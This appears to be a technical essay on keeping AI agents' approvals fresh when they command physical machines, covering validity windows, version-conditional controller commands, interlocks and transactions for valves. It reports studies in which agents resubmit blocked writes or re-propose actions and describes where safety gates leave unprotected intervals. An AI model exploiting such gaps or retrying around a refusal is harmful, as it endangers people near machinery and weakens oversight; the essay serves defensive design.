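In this order, the software finishes measuring the delay at 2.4 seconds, and that result expires at 7.4 seconds. The proof arrives at 8.4 seconds, so the system has to refuse. If the software instead measures the delay during the last 1.2 seconds of the slow check, all three results are valid at 7.2 seconds. In 1,200 simulated cases, a scheduler that works backwards in this way reduced the number of plans with expired evidence from 440 to 12. He and Yu start the five-second validity period when the measurement finishes. A cautious engineer would start it when the measurement begins, unless the tool records the exact moment of observation.

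### Conditions without a margin

The formula doesn't work for the light curtain, which reads CLEAR until a hand breaks a beam and doesn't measure how far away the hand is. Without a margin or a maximum rate to divide it by, the safe lifetime of a CLEAR reading is zero. Kopetz and Puschner put this problem to their students by asking how long the observation "The traffic light is green" stays accurate.

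A probability is a poor basis for deciding how long an approval stays valid. If someone reaches into the belt once an hour at random, the chance that it happens in a given 30 seconds is about 0.8%. With 200 restarts a day, more than one would happen with a hand in the belt, on average. Assuming random timing also underestimates the risk, because people reach into a conveyor when it has stopped, which is also when an agent would restart it.

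Engineers can sometimes replace the yes-or-no condition with a distance. Suppose a laser scanner shows nobody within four metres of the belt, with an error of at most 0.2 metres, and nobody approaches faster than two metres per second. The approval then lasts (4 − 0.2)/2 = 1.9 seconds. Engineers can also stop the condition from changing, for example by locking the guard door.

Over longer periods, even a worst-case bound on distance stops being useful, because a pedestrian could walk to any point in a corridor during a minute of reasoning and the robot could never move. Iqbal uses statistical bounds instead. The software predicts each pedestrian's path and draws a disc around the predicted position, with larger discs for later times. It sizes the discs from prediction errors in simulated scenes and makes a similar allowance for the robot straying from its own path. It then looks for the latest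 moment, up to ten seconds ahead, at which the robot could start braking and still stay clear of walls and discs. The robot follows its old plan until that deadline and then brakes, whether or not the language model has answered.

In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit a wall or a person while moving. Driving on until the deadline also cut late arrivals by up to 64%, compared with stopping whenever the model was computing. But the discs are valid only with a chosen probability, and only for pedestrians who behave like those in the calibration data. The simulated pedestrians never gave way, and in 23% of the main round's 63,000 missions one of them walked into the robot after it had stopped. The deadline could not prevent these collisions because it limits only what the robot does on old information.

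### A shield that estimates the drift

Often nobody knows the fastest possible drift. Shraga and colleagues tried to estimate it from recent behaviour in five simulators of self-adaptive systems, which are programs that adjust their own settings while running. DeltaIoT adjusts the radio links of a sensor network, SimTune tunes a simulator of cloud resources, mRUBiS repairs an online marketplace, Switch changes between image-recognition models, and SimDex assigns jobs to servers.

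Recorded runs were replayed to measure how long verdicts stay valid. A fixed rule evaluated each proposed action in the state at the time of the check, then evaluated the same action in the state K steps later. With a control cycle of a quarter of a second, a two-second delay corresponds to K = 8, although the length of a step differs between simulators.

After eight steps, the verdict had changed for 5.3% of the actions in SimDex and for 48.4% in DeltaIoT, with the others in between. These rates include actions that became acceptable as well as actions that stopped being acceptable. In mRUBiS the rate rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so a faster check would have helped. In DeltaIoT and SimTune it was already close to 48% after one step, which is about how often two unrelated coin tosses differ, so a faster check would probably have achieved little there.

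Their remedy, the Freshness-Bounded Shield, gives each approval an estimated lifetime of

δ = min( δ_max, max(m, 0) / max(vol, ε₀) ).

Here m is the distance from the reading to the limit, and vol is the recent volatility, a running average of how much the reading has changed per step. Each step updates it by

new vol = 0.1 × |latest change| + 0.9 × old vol.

The small number ε₀ prevents division by zero when the reading has not changed, and δ_max caps the result. An action goes ahead only if the original check approved it, m is positive, and the approval is at most ⌊δ⌋ steps old. Otherwise the system carries out a fallback action.

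To isolate the effect of an approval's age, the researchers used the fixed rule to give approvals, so every approval was correct when issued. The table shows the share of approvals that were wrong eight steps later. The last two columns show simplified shields that use only the margin or only the volatility.

| System | No shield | Full shield | Margin only | Volatility only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
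| DeltaIoT | 24.0% | 0% | 0% | 23.9% |
| SimTune | 24.7% | 0% | 0% | 24.0% |
| mRUBiS | 13.8% | 1.8% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Switch | 6.8% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| SimDex | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.6% |

A shield that refused every action would also score 0%, so judging a shield also requires a measure of how its refusals affect performance. Shraga and colleagues report one for DeltaIoT, the average reward per run, where a number closer to zero is better. It was −960 both without a shield and with the full one, so the refusals apparently did not reduce performance there. It fell to −1,050 with the margin-only version and to −1,200 with a fixed age limit. Every approval in this comparison was eight steps old, so an age limit that rejected any of them presumably rejected them all. Fixed limits would probably perform better if the delays varied. For the other four systems, the low rates could come partly from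 refusing many good actions.

### Why recent volatility is not a bound

If the reading can't change by more than b per step, an approval with margin m is safe for m/b steps. The shield uses vol instead of b, but vol reflects the plant's recent behavior rather than the most the reading could change in a step. The shield's calculation also leaves out sensor error.

The hydraulic hose shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the pressure has been changing by 0.2 bar per second and reads 238 bar when the pump starts, raising it by 2 bar per second. With one-second steps, and if the cap is high enough not to matter, the shield calculates:

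| Seconds since the pump started | Pressure | Estimated lifetime | Time until 250 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 238 bar | 60 s | 6 s |
| 1 | 240 bar | 26 s | 5 s |
| 2 | 242 bar | 14 s | 4 s |
| 3 | 244 bar | 8 s | 3 s |
| 4 | 246 bar | 4 s | 2 s |

The average adjusts slowly to changes, and the estimate is at least twice as long as it should be in every row. After a long calm period, the shield's approvals last longest just before a sudden change. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge this and call the shield a heuristic, not a safety certificate. For a machine near people, δ_max matters more than the average, and engineers should set δ_max from the fastest change the equipment allows.

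The limits in these simulators are also operational. An expired approval in DeltaIoT means the network loses more than 10% of its packets, and in SimDex it means jobs wait too long. These results can't be used to estimate injury rates, but they do show that correct approvals often expire within a few control cycles, and that the expiry rate varies so much between systems that it has to be measured on the plant in question.

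The researchers also replayed approvals from four small language models acting as judges: Qwen2.5 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In DeltaIoT, 11.5% to 36.8% of the actions each judge approved were unacceptable eight steps later. These figures include both actions the judge should never have approved and approvals that expired. A better model would make fewer bad judgements, but if it took longer to answer, more of its correct approvals might expire. Nobody has yet tested the shield on approvals from a language model.

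### What studies of software agents found

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 office and banking tasks in which an agent makes at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier one had read and that could change in between. With GPT-4o as the agent, they tried three remedies:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
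- A monitor that looks for risky pairs of calls found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14% in the agent's plans.
- Fusing two calls into one, so that the model doesn't reason in between, cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

Together, the remedies lowered the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten agents that operate web browsers, on nine constructed pages and five real websites. In one case, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600, and the price jumps from $500 to $700 while the agent is planning. Every agent bought the ticket. Agents that clicked on screen positions also clicked advertisements that had moved under the pointer. For one agent that failed in all 14 cases, the researchers added a program that records changes to the page during planning and cancels the action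 if it finds any. With this program, the agent failed in none of the cases over ten runs each. A warning in the prompt made no difference. The program still left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click.

The failed prompts are unlikely to work better on a conveyor. Fusing carries over well. Once the agent has decided, ordinary software should take a new reading and send the command without consulting the model again. Watching for changes during planning is also useful because it can reveal that someone opened the far door and shut it again, perhaps from the inside. But a plant changes more than a web page does, and a monitor that cancelled an action whenever the pressure moved by a tenth of a bar would cancel nearly everything. The monitor should therefore watch only for changes that affect a condition.

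The remaining gap of 0.13 seconds is more serious on a machine. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker could hardly time a change to fall within it. With enough restarts, though, a change could fall within it by accident, and a hand moving at two metres per second covers 26 centimetres in that time.

### Deadlines, lifetimes and fresh checks compared

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
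|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | A time of measurement and a trusted clock | The same number is too long near the limit and too short far from it. |
| Lifetime from the margin | Bounds on the drift and the sensor error | The bound is wrong, or the condition has no margin. |
| Fresh check before acting | Sensors and software much faster than the plant | The plant changes between the fresh reading and the effect. |

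A fixed deadline T is safe if the original check requires r ≤ L − ε − cT. For the hose, with a deadline of five seconds, the reading may be at most 237 bar. This rule is simple to build and audit, but it rejects a command at 240 bar even if the command would have arrived within a second.

A slow agent needs a fresh check before it can act. After the agent has thought for 32 seconds, its original pressure reading is useless, but a new reading may again show 238 bar. The lifetime formula then applies to the new reading. If the valve opens half a second after that reading, the fresh check must require a pressure of at most 250 − 3 − 1 = 246 bar. How short this delay can be depends on which component makes the check.

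The software must also leave no gap between the check and the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 database operations in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. When they forced a change between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same rate as with no check. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% were unsafe, so rare failures in ordinary testing are weak evidence that a gap is harmless. A check inside the write operation let no unsafe write through, as long as the hazard was on its list of conditions.

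Even a perfect fresh check covers only the listed conditions, and the agent may have had other reasons for its decision. For example, it may have decided to open the valve because a tank was running low, but someone has since filled it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about access tokens, which can remain valid after the task is complete. D'Agati and colleagues therefore give each command a freshness window and a deadline as well as conditions. The deadline shouldn't be so short that people have to reconfirm constantly, because tired people tend to grant blanket permission.

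Agents often retry after a refusal, but how often depends heavily on what they are told about it. When Zheng and colleagues blocked writes that had become unsafe, agents that learned only that the record had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy, resubmitted the write in 48.2% of cases. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and its current value.

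## Deciding where the last check runs

Even if ordinary software takes a fresh reading and sends its command at once, the plant can change between the two steps. In the browser experiments, this gap was about 0.13 seconds. On a machine, its length depends largely on which component makes the last check. A gateway can look up a copy of the machine's state before sending the command, or the controller can test its own state in the same cycle that it switches on the motor.

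### Conditional writes

Programmers close such gaps with conditional writes, and the basic operation is compare-and-set. A program supplies an expected value and a new value, and the processor stores the new value only if the current value matches the expected one. The processor checks and writes in one indivisible step, so no other program can change the value in between.

Similarly, the HTTP specification that Fielding edited lets a client attach a precondition to a request, and the server tests the precondition before carrying out the request. This prevents a "lost update", in which one person saves a page and accidentally overwrites someone else's changes. The client sends an identifier for the version it started from, and the server refuses the new text if somebody has saved another version since.

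Comparing a value at two times can miss changes in between. If the operator pauses the line and then resumes it, the mode is RUN both times. A version number that increases with every change would go from 7 to 9, revealing the interruption.

### Permissives and interlocks

Industrial controllers also execute commands conditionally. According to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which presents a tool for verifying controller programs, a controller starts each cycle, or scan, by copying all its inputs. It then runs its program on that snapshot and sets its outputs. A scan typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds. The program can therefore test a condition and switch on a motor within one scan, without waiting for a network message.

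Manufacturers distinguish permissives from interlocks. Rockwell Automation's *Process Permissives (PPERM)* describes conditions that must normally be true before equipment can start, which the controller ignores once the equipment is running. The conditions in Rockwell's *Process Interlocks (PINTLK)* can also stop running equipment, so the controller evaluates them all the time. D'Agati and colleagues use "interlock" for a test that the controller makes once, in the scan that executes a command. In Rockwell's terms, that test is closer to a permissive, and it protects only the start of a movement.

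### What an action intent contains

In D'Agati and colleagues' system, an agent sends an action intent, which combines a command with the assumptions behind it. For RESUME, it might contain the following:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number, so that sending the same intent twice doesn't release it twice |
| Source | The planner (for the log only) |
| Decision time | 10:32:04.12 |
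| Freshness window | 2 seconds |
| Deadline | 3 seconds |
| Preconditions | The line is in RUN, and the gripper is open |
| Safety constraints | Further conditions that the agent considers essential |
| Action, target and parameters | RESUME, the conveyor, 0.1 metres per second |
| Degradation policy | None, or reduced speed |
| Priority | Used when two intents compete for the same machine |

With these values, the runtime, XAIR, must validate the intent within two seconds of the decision, and the gateway must make its last check within three. The agent supplies the decision time, and it should enter the time of its observation so that both limits include the time it spends reasoning. The agent also writes the "safety constraints", which nobody certifies.

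### From the store to the controller

XAIR first validates the intent against the central store and records the version of the state it read. Just before release, the gateway reads the store again. It sends the command only if the conditions are still true, the deadline hasn't passed and the version hasn't changed.

The store is a replica, so it can lag behind the controller. When the operator pauses the line, the controller changes the mode at once, and the store receives the change a little later. The gateway therefore misses any pause that hasn't reached the store when it reads the mode, as well as any pause that comes after it reads. The unprotected interval starts one copying delay before the gateway reads the store and ends when the controller acts on the command.

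XAIR can also commit the authorization through the store, which compares the version, checks the deadline and records the authorization in a single operation that no update can interrupt. Every pause therefore falls clearly before or after the authorization, and an investigator can later find commands whose conditions changed after the commit. But the command still has to travel to the controller, so the commit doesn't shorten the unprotected interval. In the tests, it added 0.01 to 0.19 milliseconds between validation and release.

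Closing the interval requires a check in the controller, which D'Agati and colleagues build in two ways. With an interlock, the controller tests the conditions on its own state in the same scan that executes the command. With a version-conditional command, the gateway sends the version of the controller's state that the store check used, and the controller executes the command only if that version is still current. If the conditions were true at version 7 and the controller is still at version 7, they are still true, so the controller doesn't need to be programmed with them.

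This reasoning depends on five assumptions:

1. **The controller is the only component that writes the state.** If a maintenance tool changes the mode directly in memory, the version may stay at 7.
2. **The version advances whenever a variable in the conditions changes.** Ideally, nothing else advances it.
3. **The store receives each state together with its version.** Otherwise the check could read RUN from before a pause and version 8 from after it. The controller would also be at version 8 and would start the belt on a paused line.
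4. **The controller never reuses a version while a command may still carry it.** This must hold across restarts as well.
5. **The check and the effect happen in the same scan.** Otherwise the mode could change in between.

### One pause at different moments

Suppose XAIR validates RESUME at 0 milliseconds, the gateway reads the store at 10, and the controller executes the command in a scan at 20. Changes take 5 milliseconds to reach the store. The table shows what happens to the belt when the operator's pause comes at different times. The last two columns assume that the gateway also compares versions.

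| Operator's action | Gateway checks conditions only | Gateway also compares versions | Interlock in the scan | Version-conditional command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at 3 ms | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Pause at 7 ms | Starts while paused | Starts while paused | Refused | Refused |
| Pause at 14 ms | Starts while paused | Starts while paused | Refused | Refused |
| Pause at 2 ms, resume at 4 ms | Starts | Refused | Refused | Refused |
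| Pause at 12 ms, resume at 16 ms | Starts | Starts | Starts | Refused |
| Pause at 25 ms | Starts, then stops | Starts, then stops | Starts, then stops | Starts, then stops |

The gateway's check has an unprotected interval of 15 milliseconds, from 5 to 20. The pause at 7 milliseconds falls within this interval, even though it comes before the gateway's reading.

No operator can pause a line and resume it within four milliseconds, so the version-conditional command's advantage over the interlock matters mainly when software switches the mode, the network is slow, or commands wait in the controller's queue. Undoing a pause isn't always dangerous either. At the assembly station, a pause also cancels the guard reset, so an interlock that tests `guard.reset` blocks RESUME until somebody has looked inside and pressed the button. After that, restarting may well be safe, although there may no longer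 be a good reason for the planner to do it.

All four methods miss a pause that begins and ends while the planner is still planning, because XAIR doesn't record the first version until validation. To detect such a pause, the planner would have to record the version when it observes the line and send that version with the intent.

### What the experiments measured

D'Agati and colleagues tried the different release paths with an emulated controller that had a 10-millisecond scan. In 1,100 trials per path, they paused the line up to 200 milliseconds after the agent submitted its command. In another 1,000 trials, they resumed it shortly afterwards. These are the results when the gateway rechecked the store without a commit:

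| Release path | Executed on a paused line (pause only, 1,100 trials) | Executed on a paused line (pause and resume, 1,000 trials) | Executed after an undone pause (1,000 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional command | 567 | 277 | 277 |
| Interlock | 0 | 0 | 285 |
| Version-conditional command | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unconditional command did no better with an atomic commit, and acted on a paused line in 569 of 1,100 trials. All paths executed every valid command in the control trials.

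The zeros follow from the design. A controller that tests the mode in the scan that starts the belt can't start it when that mode reads as paused, and a controller that compares versions will detect any advance in the version. D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge this and call these results conformance tests, which show that the version arrived intact and that the program works as intended. Another conformance test paused and resumed the line while the gateway was waiting to make its check. Gates without versions released all 250 commands, while gates with versions released none. A general-purpose policy engine also released none once it received the versions, so the protection comes from the versions rather than from XAIR.

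The 567 and the 285 were not fixed in advance, but they depend on when the researchers chose to pause the line. Had they placed every pause 150 milliseconds after submission, the first number would probably have been close to zero on this testbed. The useful measurement is the position of the unprotected interval:

| Connection between the components | When at least half of the pauses escaped the store check |
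|---|---|
| Containers on one server, with simulated network delays | 6 to 16 ms after submission |
| Local Wi-Fi network | 20 to 40 ms |
| Wide-area network | From 160 ms up to 200 ms, the longest delay tested |

The time between the gateway's reading and its release of the command was much shorter, at 1 to 2 milliseconds on the server and about 4 on small embedded boards. Most of the interval therefore comes from copying and transport, so a faster gateway would shorten it only slightly.

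D'Agati and colleagues used a month-scale replay and an analysis of a job shop's production log to measure how often a decision to use an idle machine was out of date by the time of release. After a one-minute wait, usually under 1% of decisions were out of date, but the share was 14% when the decision came at the moment the machine became idle. After an hour, it was between 5% and 43%, depending on when the plant made its decisions. The log comes from a single plant, so these percentages may not apply elsewhere.

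### False refusals

Comparing versions can block valid commands. Suppose the store has one version for everything it contains. If a temperature sensor in another part of the building reports a new value between validation and the gateway's check, the version advances and the gateway refuses RESUME.

If such updates arrive at random at an average rate λ, and Δ is the time between the two readings of the version, the probability of refusing a valid command is

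1 − e^(−λΔ).

If updates arrive at regular intervals, the predicted refusal rate is λΔ, up to a maximum of 1. With one global version, the gateway on the server refused 12% of valid commands at 20 updates per second and 64% at 100. Both figures fit the rule for regular updates with a Δ of about six milliseconds. On the embedded boards, where the check took longer, the gateway refused 95% to 99% at 100 updates per second. The formula is less accurate there and mostly underestimates the rate, by up to 13 percentage points.

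Engineers can't do much about Δ, but they can reduce λ by choosing what advances the version:

| What advances the version | Effect on valid commands |
|---|---|
| Any update in the store | 64% refused at 100 updates per second |
| A changed value among those the command reads | None refused because of unrelated updates, but 37% refused when a pressure reading changed constantly |
| A condition becoming true or false | None refused in either test |

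The pressure readings came from a recording of a hydraulic test rig. The condition was that the pressure stay below 250 bar, which it did throughout, so every refusal was unnecessary. A version number that changes only when the condition becomes true or false stays the same as the pressure moves between 220 and 230 bar. It advances if the pressure crosses 250, even if the pressure then drops back, provided that somebody writes the high reading to the store.

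Tracking whether conditions are true slows updates, because the store must re-evaluate the affected conditions each time. With 10,000 registered conditions and updates that each touched a tenth of them, the original version of the store managed only about five updates per second, and the median update took 206 milliseconds. When updates are slow, a pause reaches the store later, which lengthens the unprotected interval. The researchers didn't measure how many outdated commands would get through in that time.

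Keeping a single version for all of a controller's variables can prevent valid commands from executing. In one test, the controller had three fast-changing variables besides the line's mode. With one version for all of them, 37% of valid commands failed to execute at 60 changes per second, and all of them failed at 300. With a version for the mode alone, the controller refused none of 800 valid commands. Permission systems can have the same problem. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) keeps one version for all of an agent's permissions, so a change to one also invalidates actions that depend on others.

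### A proof about separate steps

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, tries to prove that no system can guarantee its conditions if it evaluates and executes a command in separate steps. In such a split system, the environment can act between the decision and the execution, and the rules may not allow the action in the resulting state. An atomic system decides and executes in a single step.

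The proof constructs a run of the split system that goes wrong:

1. In state s the action is admissible, and the check allows it.
2. The environment changes the state to s*, in which the action is inadmissible.
3. The system executes the action in s*, because it has already recorded the approval.

An atomic system can't produce this run. If it checks and executes before the change, the action is admissible. If it checks after the change, it evaluates s* and doesn't execute. Reading more data doesn't help a split system, and neither does a second check before execution, because the environment can act after that check too, as with the pause at 14 milliseconds.

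The argument is sound for RESUME, but the theorem as stated needs a stronger assumption. Fernandez assumes that the check allows some admissible action in some state and that the environment can make some action inadmissible, but these need not be the same action. For example, a machine might have two commands, a photograph that is always admissible and a restart that never is. Both assumptions hold, yet a split system with a correct check never does anything inadmissible, because it refuses every restart. The proof needs one action that the check allows in a state from which the environment can make that action inadmissible.

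Two further assumptions limit how the theorem applies to machines: the environment can change any number of times between the check and the action, and the check never refuses an admissible action outright, although it may pass the question to a person. Neither holds for the hydraulic hose. Its pressure can rise only so fast, and the check refuses to open the valve above 246 bar to allow for that rise. As long as the bounds are correct, the pressure can't exceed 250 bar when the valve opens, even though the check and the opening are separate steps. Fernandez accepts that split systems can be useful when conditions are conservative or when a probabilistic guarantee is enough.

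An event that is rare at one machine can be frequent across many. If an operator pauses the line once an hour at random, the chance that the pause falls within a given 15-millisecond interval is about one in 240,000. With 200 restarts a day, this would happen about once every three years at one station, but almost daily across 1,000 stations. The real rate is probably higher, because pauses don't come at random.

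Whether a system is atomic also depends on which state the conditions concern. Fernandez classifies the Agent Control Protocol, another of Fernandez's designs, as atomic because a ledger issues and uses up a single-use token in one operation. This classification holds for conditions on the ledger. If the token authorizes opening a valve outside the ledger, using the token and opening the valve are separate steps again.

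### Waiting for a person

When the check is inconclusive, the system can refer the decision to a person. Fernandez calls this escalation and shows that it doesn't remove the problem. The person may approve a restart based on what the screen shows, and the line may change before the system restarts it. The guarantee therefore holds only if the system rechecks the conditions after the approval and executes the command in the same step.

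*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates the failure with files. One agent session read a file and queued a change for approval, and a second session changed the file in the meantime. After the approval, the dispatcher checked the actor, the file, the type of operation and the version of the permissions, but not whether the file had changed since the first session read it. It overwrote the newer contents. This was a single run, but it shows that an approval can be out of date even if nobody has withdrawn it.

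*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, addresses such delays. The server computes a fingerprint of the relevant state when the agent prepares an action. If the fingerprint has changed by the time a person approves the action, the server refuses it and the agent must prepare it again. This covers the whole wait, including the person's deliberation. But D'Agati and colleagues point out that the server makes this comparison at the gateway, so on a machine it would still check a replica. An engineer could combine the two ideas by showing the person the line's version along with its state and sending that version to the controller.

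The longer wait increases false refusals. If the line's mode changes once every ten minutes on average and a confirmation takes one minute, λΔ = 0.1 and the controller would refuse about 9.5% of approved commands. Those refusals are probably worth accepting for a restart near people, since each one means the line changed after the person looked.

### Matching the command to its approval

Checking the right conditions at the right moment doesn't help if the controller receives a different command from the one that passed the check. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three AI agent products. In five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what the product executed. For example, a person approved a run on one computer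 and the product ran it on another, or the screen left out some of the command's arguments. Fast checks and version numbers wouldn't have been enough to prevent these 12 failures. The paper specifically selected advisories describing both kinds of failure, so the counts don't show how common they are.

On a machine, such a mismatch can be a wrong number. Das (2026), in *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation*, describes how a plant might prevent it. The document is an Internet-Draft by an independent inventor, and it is not a standard. It calls itself a work in progress, expires in February 2027, mentions a related patent application and reports no experiments. Its list of failures is nevertheless useful:

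| What has to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Value and units | Somebody approves 80.0, and the system sends 800.0. |
| Device and signal | The approval is for valve PCV-12, and the command goes to PCV-21. |
| Operating mode | A remote command arrives while a technician has the machine in local mode. |
| Number of uses | The system repeats a command that has already moved the machine once. |
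| Safety settings | Somebody sets a flag to bypass an interlock after the approval. |

In Das's scheme, a protected component checks the command and computes a digest (a short fingerprint) of its device, signal, value, units, mode and other fields. It then issues a single-use authorization that is valid for a few seconds, only for this digest and one destination. The last software component that can refuse the command recomputes the digest from what it has received, so an approval for 8.0 bar doesn't work for 18.0 bar. If the digests match, this component uses up the authorization and drives the output in one step.

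Both sides have to write values in the same form before they compute the digest, since 1.5 bar and 150 kilopascals are the same pressure but produce different digests. The digest protects only what is in the command. At the assembly station, a plain RESUME could pass unchanged while the motor drive still has its full-speed setting. So the command should include the speed, and the controller should set the drive to that speed before it starts the belt.

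Das suggests placing the final check in a gateway in front of old equipment that can't process authorizations. This is practical, but the controller's state can still change after the gateway's check. The draft's text requires the last component to recheck the interlocks for a command that has waited in a queue, but its sample program has no separate test for this at that point, so anyone using the proposal would have to add one. They would also have to close every other route to the same output, since an agent that can write directly to the controller's registers doesn't need an authorization.

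An approval can also end while the machine's state stays the same. If a supervisor withdraws permission for a restart, the line's version is still 7, so a command conditional on that version still executes. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the receiving component checks and uses up together with the action. The service can't recall a reservation, so the action may still happen after the withdrawal, until the reservation expires.

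### Commands that arrive twice

Single-use authorizations prevent an old command from working again, but an agent can request a new authorization. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 10,152 cases in which the outcome of an action was unclear. In 39.8% of them, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% when the action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost. A system that tracked only which tokens had been used blocked the old token every time but issued a new one for each repeated request.

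The identifier in D'Agati and colleagues' intents has the same weakness if the agent creates a new one when it replans. Repeating RESUME may do little, because the belt is already running. But if JOG moves the belt forward 10 centimetres, a second JOG moves it another 10, perhaps into someone's hand.

Xu and colleagues instead keep a permanent record of each confirmation, the action it covers and how many times the system may carry it out. A new token for the same confirmation leads back to the same record. In their tests, this prevented all repeated executions, as long as the receiving system recognized a retry and returned the earlier result. Without such a receiver, the record still limits how many times the system admits an action, but a crash after the physical effect but before its confirmation can make the effect happen twice.

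Engineers can often make a machine command harmless to repeat. "Move the belt to position 40" has the same result however many times it arrives, while "move the belt forward by 10" moves the belt further each time. If a machine only accepts the second kind of command, the controller could increase a version number after each movement and reject any copy that carries the old number. The agent must then check the belt's new position before trying again.

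### What the controller can't control

The evidence for checks in the scan comes from software tests. D'Agati and colleagues ran their main tests on an emulated controller and repeated them on OpenPLC, a program that turns an ordinary computer into an industrial controller. On OpenPLC, about one in six unconditional commands acted on a paused line, and none of 180 did with either controller-side check. But the "effect" in these tests was a write to a register, a number in the controller's memory, and no motor turned. On a real machine, the motor drive adds further delay, and a fault in the drive or its wiring can start the belt without any command.

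The OpenPLC program also violated the fourth assumption. Its version reset to zero after a restart, and its 16-bit counter wrapped around after about 327 seconds. Neither problem could affect the results, because no controller restarted during the tests and the deadlines were much shorter than the wraparound time. A real plant would need a larger counter and a number that changes with each restart.

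Conditions about people are harder to check because no computer controls the position of a hand. The controller only reads the light curtain's input, and people can move between reads. In a scan of 10 milliseconds, a hand moving at two metres per second travels 2 centimetres after the controller has copied its inputs, and in a scan of 100 milliseconds it travels 20. For this condition, even a check in the controller is a split system, so the curtain must be far enough from the belt that a hand can't reach it before the controller reacts.

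The far door is easier because engineers can give the controller control of it. They can fit a lock that only the controller can open, have the controller lock the door and confirm the bolt's position before it starts the belt, and keep the door locked until the belt has stopped. Nobody can then open the door between the last check and the effect. Anyone already inside still depends on the guard reset for protection.

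## Coordinating actions that span several steps or devices

A locked door keeps one condition true for one machine. Many tasks need several machines to move in the right order, and a fault can leave the plant stuck between two steps. Suppose a dairy uses the same pipe for milk and for cleaning fluid. Valve A connects the pipe to the milk tank, and valve B lets in a hot caustic solution. To clean the pipe, an agent has to close A and then open B. (The example leaves out the valves that send the fluid to a drain.)

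| Valve A | Valve B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Closed | Milk can flow, as in normal production. |
| Closed | Closed | Nothing flows. This is safe until the milk left in the pipe spoils. |
| Open | Open | Caustic solution can get into the milk tank. |
| Closed | Open | The solution cleans the pipe. |

If the agent closes A first, both valves are closed for a while, which is harmless, but if it opens B first, both are open, which is dangerous. Other equipment may need the opposite order. For example, if the two valves supplied a reactor with cooling water from separate pumps, a few seconds with both closed could be worse than a few seconds with both open. Sending both commands at once doesn't avoid the problem, because valves take time to move, so the dairy's valves would both be partly open for a few seconds.

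### Transactions and two-phase commit

Databases use a well-tested method, the transaction, to group operations that belong together so that either all of them take effect or none does. If a bank's computer crashes after subtracting money from one account but before adding it to another, the database uses its log to restore the first balance.

When the accounts are on different computers, a coordinator can use two-phase commit:

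1. The coordinator asks each computer to prepare. Each one checks that it can make the change, locks the data and saves enough information to complete or undo the change later. It then answers yes or no.
2. If every answer is yes, the coordinator records the decision to commit and tells all the computers to apply their changes. Otherwise it tells them to abort.

A computer that has answered yes can't withdraw that answer. If the coordinator crashes before sending its decision, that computer may have to keep its data locked until the coordinator recovers.

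The first phase works for valves too. Each valve's controller can confirm that the valve has compressed air, that nobody has switched it to manual mode and that no other task has reserved it. The coordinator can still withdraw at this point, because nothing has moved.

Two-phase commit can fail in its second phase when it controls physical devices. A database can reliably commit because it has already saved everything it needs, but a valve that has passed every check can still jam. If the coordinator commands valve A to close and valve B to open, B may open while A stays open, even though both controllers reported that they were ready. The system therefore has to measure that A is closed before it sends the command to B.

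Databases make four promises about transactions, known by the initials ACID. Machines can keep only parts of them:

| Promise | In a database | At the dairy |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All changes take effect, or the database undoes them. | The agent can close B again, but the caustic solution stays in the milk. |
| Consistency | Every committed state obeys the rules. | The states in between must be safe too, because liquid flows during them. |
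| Isolation | Other transactions don't use half-finished results. | Other programs can wait, but liquids and people can't be isolated in this way. |
| Durability | Committed changes survive a crash. | The record survives, but somebody may turn the valve by hand. |

In *A Transactional Framework for Programming Wireless Sensor/Actor Networks*, Demirbas adapts transactions to devices that communicate by radio, citing chemical hazards from inconsistent regulator valves as one reason. One device broadcasts new values to its neighbours, which store them provisionally and acknowledge them. If an acknowledgement is missing or a neighbour reports a conflict, the sender broadcasts a cancellation. Otherwise, all the devices apply the values when a countdown ends.

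This makes the devices act at the same moment, but a device that misses the cancellation acts alone. Demirbas assumes that repeated cancellations eventually arrive, and notes that an assumption like this is unavoidable because no protocol can guarantee agreement if any message may get lost. For valve B, engineers should choose the opposite default, so that it stays closed unless it receives a command to open.

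### Transactuations

In *Transactuations*, Sengupta, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues (2019) gave up on rolling back devices in smart homes, where programs read sensors and control locks, fans and alarms. They distinguished soft state, the data a program stores, from hard state, the condition of the devices. A program can restore soft state at any time, but it can't take back water that a dispenser has released.

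A program can fail when its record of a device's state doesn't match the device's actual state. For example, one security program turns on a siren when it detects an intruder and then sets a flag, `alarmActive`, to true. If radio interference blocks the command, the siren stays silent but the flag is still true. When the sensors detect the intruder again, the program does nothing, because the flag indicates that the siren is already sounding.

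Researchers analysed 182 published smart-home programs and found 99 in which failures could have unintended effects, such as exhaust fans that never turn on, fire alarms that never ring and doors that stay unlocked in an empty house.

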